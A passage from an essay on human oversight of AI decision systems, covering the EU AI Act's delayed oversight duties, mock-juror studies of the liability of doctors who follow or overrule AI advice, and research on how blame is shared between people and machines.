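None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments published that July on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended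 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Most of the Act began to apply in August 2026, including the right to an explanation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. The amendments that postponed part of the Act also weakened a separate duty on organisations, which now need only support the development of their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

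It will be hard to tell whether an organisation has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests do not easily cover effective oversight. An inspector can more easily check that a manual mentions automation bias than that an overseer resists it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and gives too little weight to design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can do little about a deployer who gives an overseer 200 cases a day. Even overseers who are aware of the bias may not avoid it, since Skitka's error training did not reduce omission errors.

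### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule an AI system

Doctors can be sued over a single decision, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge them as jurors would. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such study by Bernstein, who also ran the X-ray experiment. More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system had also examined the image, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often it made errors.

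| What participants read about the AI system (brain bleed case) | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI system | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its "normal" verdicts were wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When he overruled a correct alert, he lost the support of almost a fifth of the jurors, compared with when he had no AI. It may have helped him slightly when the AI made the same mistake, but the 6-point difference could easily be chance. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect, and that learning its error rates corrects this assumption.

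*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a follow-up experiment in which all 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version he read the scan once, with the AI's result already in front of him. In the other he read it first without the AI and then again with it. Seventy-five percent of participants sided with the patient after the single reading and 53 percent after the double reading, a difference with a 95 percent interval, calculated from these results, of about 11 to 33 points. The radiologist's error and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions, so the jurors gave him credit for his method. This resembles process accountability, although the experiment doesn't show whether they thought he had been more careful or just more independent.

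In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected treatment advice from an AI system. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

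| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | The same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | The other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' averages, but its other figures imply 6.07.)

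Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended what he did, whichever dose he gave, which is a small effect (*d* of about 0.26). The AI's agreement raised ratings significantly only for the standard dose among the German public, and only for the nonstandard dose among German doctors. It did not significantly lower ratings in any group. These results give little support to legal scholars' worry that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. The analysis excludes 43 percent of participants because they didn't finish or failed attention checks, so those who remained may have been more careful readers than an average jury.

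All these people read a short text and answered alone. Real jurors hear witnesses from both sides and argue with one another, and either of these could strengthen or weaken the effect of an ignored alert.

### Deferring and checking defensively

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey cited in the same review, 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI system, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

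A radiologist who expects to face people like Bernstein's jurors has a reason to defer to an AI alert, but perhaps a weaker one than the percentages suggest. Suppose that losing a lawsuit would hurt her 100 times as much as ordering an unneeded scan, and that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit. If she cares only about these costs, she should order a further scan whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is above

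1 / (1 + 100*w*)

where *w* is the chance that a jury would side with the patient. With the mock jurors' percentages as *w*, her threshold is 1.8 percent without an AI system and 1.3 percent if the AI has raised an alert. The alert also makes a bleed more likely, which is a good medical reason to order the scan. Only the scans she orders because the threshold has dropped from 1.8 to 1.3 percent are defensive, and there may not be many of them. In this example, fear of missing a bleed makes her cautious with or without the AI.

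An AI verdict of "normal" instead raises her threshold to 2.0 percent, or to 2.9 percent if she expects the jury to hear how often such verdicts are wrong. Protecting her from unfair blame could therefore make her slightly less careful.

She could also read every scan twice because it looks better in court. A proper first reading, without the AI's result, gives her an independent opinion and might catch errors. But she could just glance at the scan, record "normal" and then open the AI's result. The mock jurors' sympathy depended on what they read about the procedure, and a hospital's records might not show how carefully she had followed it. When time is short, an extra reading of an easy scan leaves less time for a difficult one.

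Unlike the examiner in the hospital game, a jury meets only if something goes wrong, and it already knows how the case ended. Someone who expects to face a jury will concentrate on avoiding the mistakes that lead to lawsuits, and patients rarely sue over unnecessary scans.

### Sharing blame with a machine

Radiologists have professional duties that most people who work with AI do not. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 people, on how people divide responsibility in a more ordinary job. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The first member was always human, the second was either an AI system or another human, and nothing in the story showed who was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between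 the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more for the first member.

The first member's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI rather than a colleague. Participants who imagined being the first member gave themselves 48 points alongside an AI and 41 alongside a colleague in the first experiment. Those who judged someone else gave that person about 65 points alongside an AI and 51 alongside a colleague when the harm was serious. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to act. Perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect in their second experiment, but participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit.

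Participants couldn't use the scale to assign responsibility to the bank or the company that built the AI. Those who thought a machine couldn't be responsible had to give the points to the employee, even if they would rather have blamed her employer. The researchers didn't preregister the experiments. In the first one, answers about an AI teammate varied much more than those about a colleague (a standard deviation of 33 versus 24), so an overseer can't safely predict how any one manager will judge her part.

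*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) presented 628 people, across three experiments, with accidents in driving, medicine and war in which a person and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and blamed the human and the machine about equally for doing so. In the third experiment, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. With roughly 200 people each, the experiments may have missed a small difference. But the result conflicts with a survey of almost 5,000 people about cars in which a human and a computer share the driving. Respondents blamed the human more when both had made mistakes (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Semi-Autonomous Cars*).

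Whether one party supervises the other may explain some of this. In Meier and colleagues' stories, as in lateral control, neither party had to supervise the other. If the agent in the hospital game wasted its nurses, people might well blame the agent. In supervisory control, failing to correct the machine is a mistake, so the overseer can break a norm by doing nothing.

### Can people do the job the rules give them?

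A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with complex automation can instead protect the technology and its makers by taking the blame. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-panel light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Many people blamed the operators, although the plant's design had misled them. Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest person, however little control that person had, though she doesn't claim that operators never make mistakes.

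The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* suggests that operators may also blame themselves. In the last of its ten situations, every available action led to a crash, yet participants with a choice felt more responsible than those without one. This doesn't prove that useless choices create guilt, because participants didn't know their choice was useless, and some had earlier crashed drones they could have saved. But it shows that an organisation could make an overseer feel responsible by giving her options that can't prevent the harm.

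In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what most of them require, because they follow wrong advice, override good advice and can't easily tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies do harm, because having an overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* similarly warns that people may trust an AI system more because they assume a human will prevent bad outcomes. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest argues that an overseer required to do something she can't reliably do breaches her duty just by operating the system, which makes her a "liability sponge" for its defects.

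This last argument fits the AI Act less well than it seems to. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on providers and deployers, so they, rather than the overseer, may have broken the Act if she can't do her job. She is in more danger from courts applying negligence law, professional disciplinary bodies and her employer, and the Act doesn't stop any of them from deciding that she should have noticed the problem.

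Green's evidence that people oversee badly is strong, but overseers may still be useful. Skitka's students noticed more than half of the events that their monitor missed. Catching that many errors may be well worth an overseer's salary, so long as the organisation doesn't rely on her to catch them all. People can also know things that a system doesn't, as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County seem to have. And an applicant can at least try to persuade a human overseer to change her mind.

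Performance also depends on conditions that an employer can change, such as workload, time and access to independent evidence. This is the best argument for rules like Article 26, but the argument holds only if someone checks that the conditions are good enough. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. An employer could test the oversight by slipping known errors into ordinary cases and counting how many the overseer catches. If she caught very few, the employer would have to redesign the job or stop counting her as a safeguard. It would also be harder to blame her later for missing a similar error.

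The overseer need not bear the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes that the law distinguish oversight arrangements by how effective they are and assign responsibility accordingly, to avoid scapegoating. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, considers what duties of care the enterprise should have when people and AI systems decide together. Making the employer pay damages would remove much of the financial threat to an individual overseer, but it would do less to protect her reputation or to keep a manager from scapegoating her.

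### From the laboratory to the workplace

Boredom and the rarity of errors probably make real oversight harder than the tasks in experiments on accountability, but training and higher stakes may make people more careful.

| | In the experiments | In real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Length of work | 16 minutes in the hospital game; about an hour in Skitka's flights | Whole shifts, for months or years |
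| Expertise | Mostly students; some pilots and radiologists | Usually trained staff, though experts also show automation bias |
| Stakes | Course credit or a small payment; nobody gets hurt | Patients' health, defendants' liberty, the overseer's job |
| Frequency of machine errors | 12 of 100 events in Skitka's flights; 12 of 90 X-rays; 20 or 40 percent in Shah and Bliss's task | Often unknown and possibly much lower; one fault can affect many cases, as in Allegheny County |
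| Audience | Usually one unfamiliar expert or researcher, who may never appear | Managers, regulators, courts and the people affected, whose wishes are often easy to guess |
| Power to intervene | Usually a free choice that takes one click | Anything from a stop button to ten seconds for a veto; an override may need a supervisor's approval |
| What the person must justify | A strategy, accuracy or speed, announced in advance | Often only overrides, or only decisions that ended badly; sometimes nothing |
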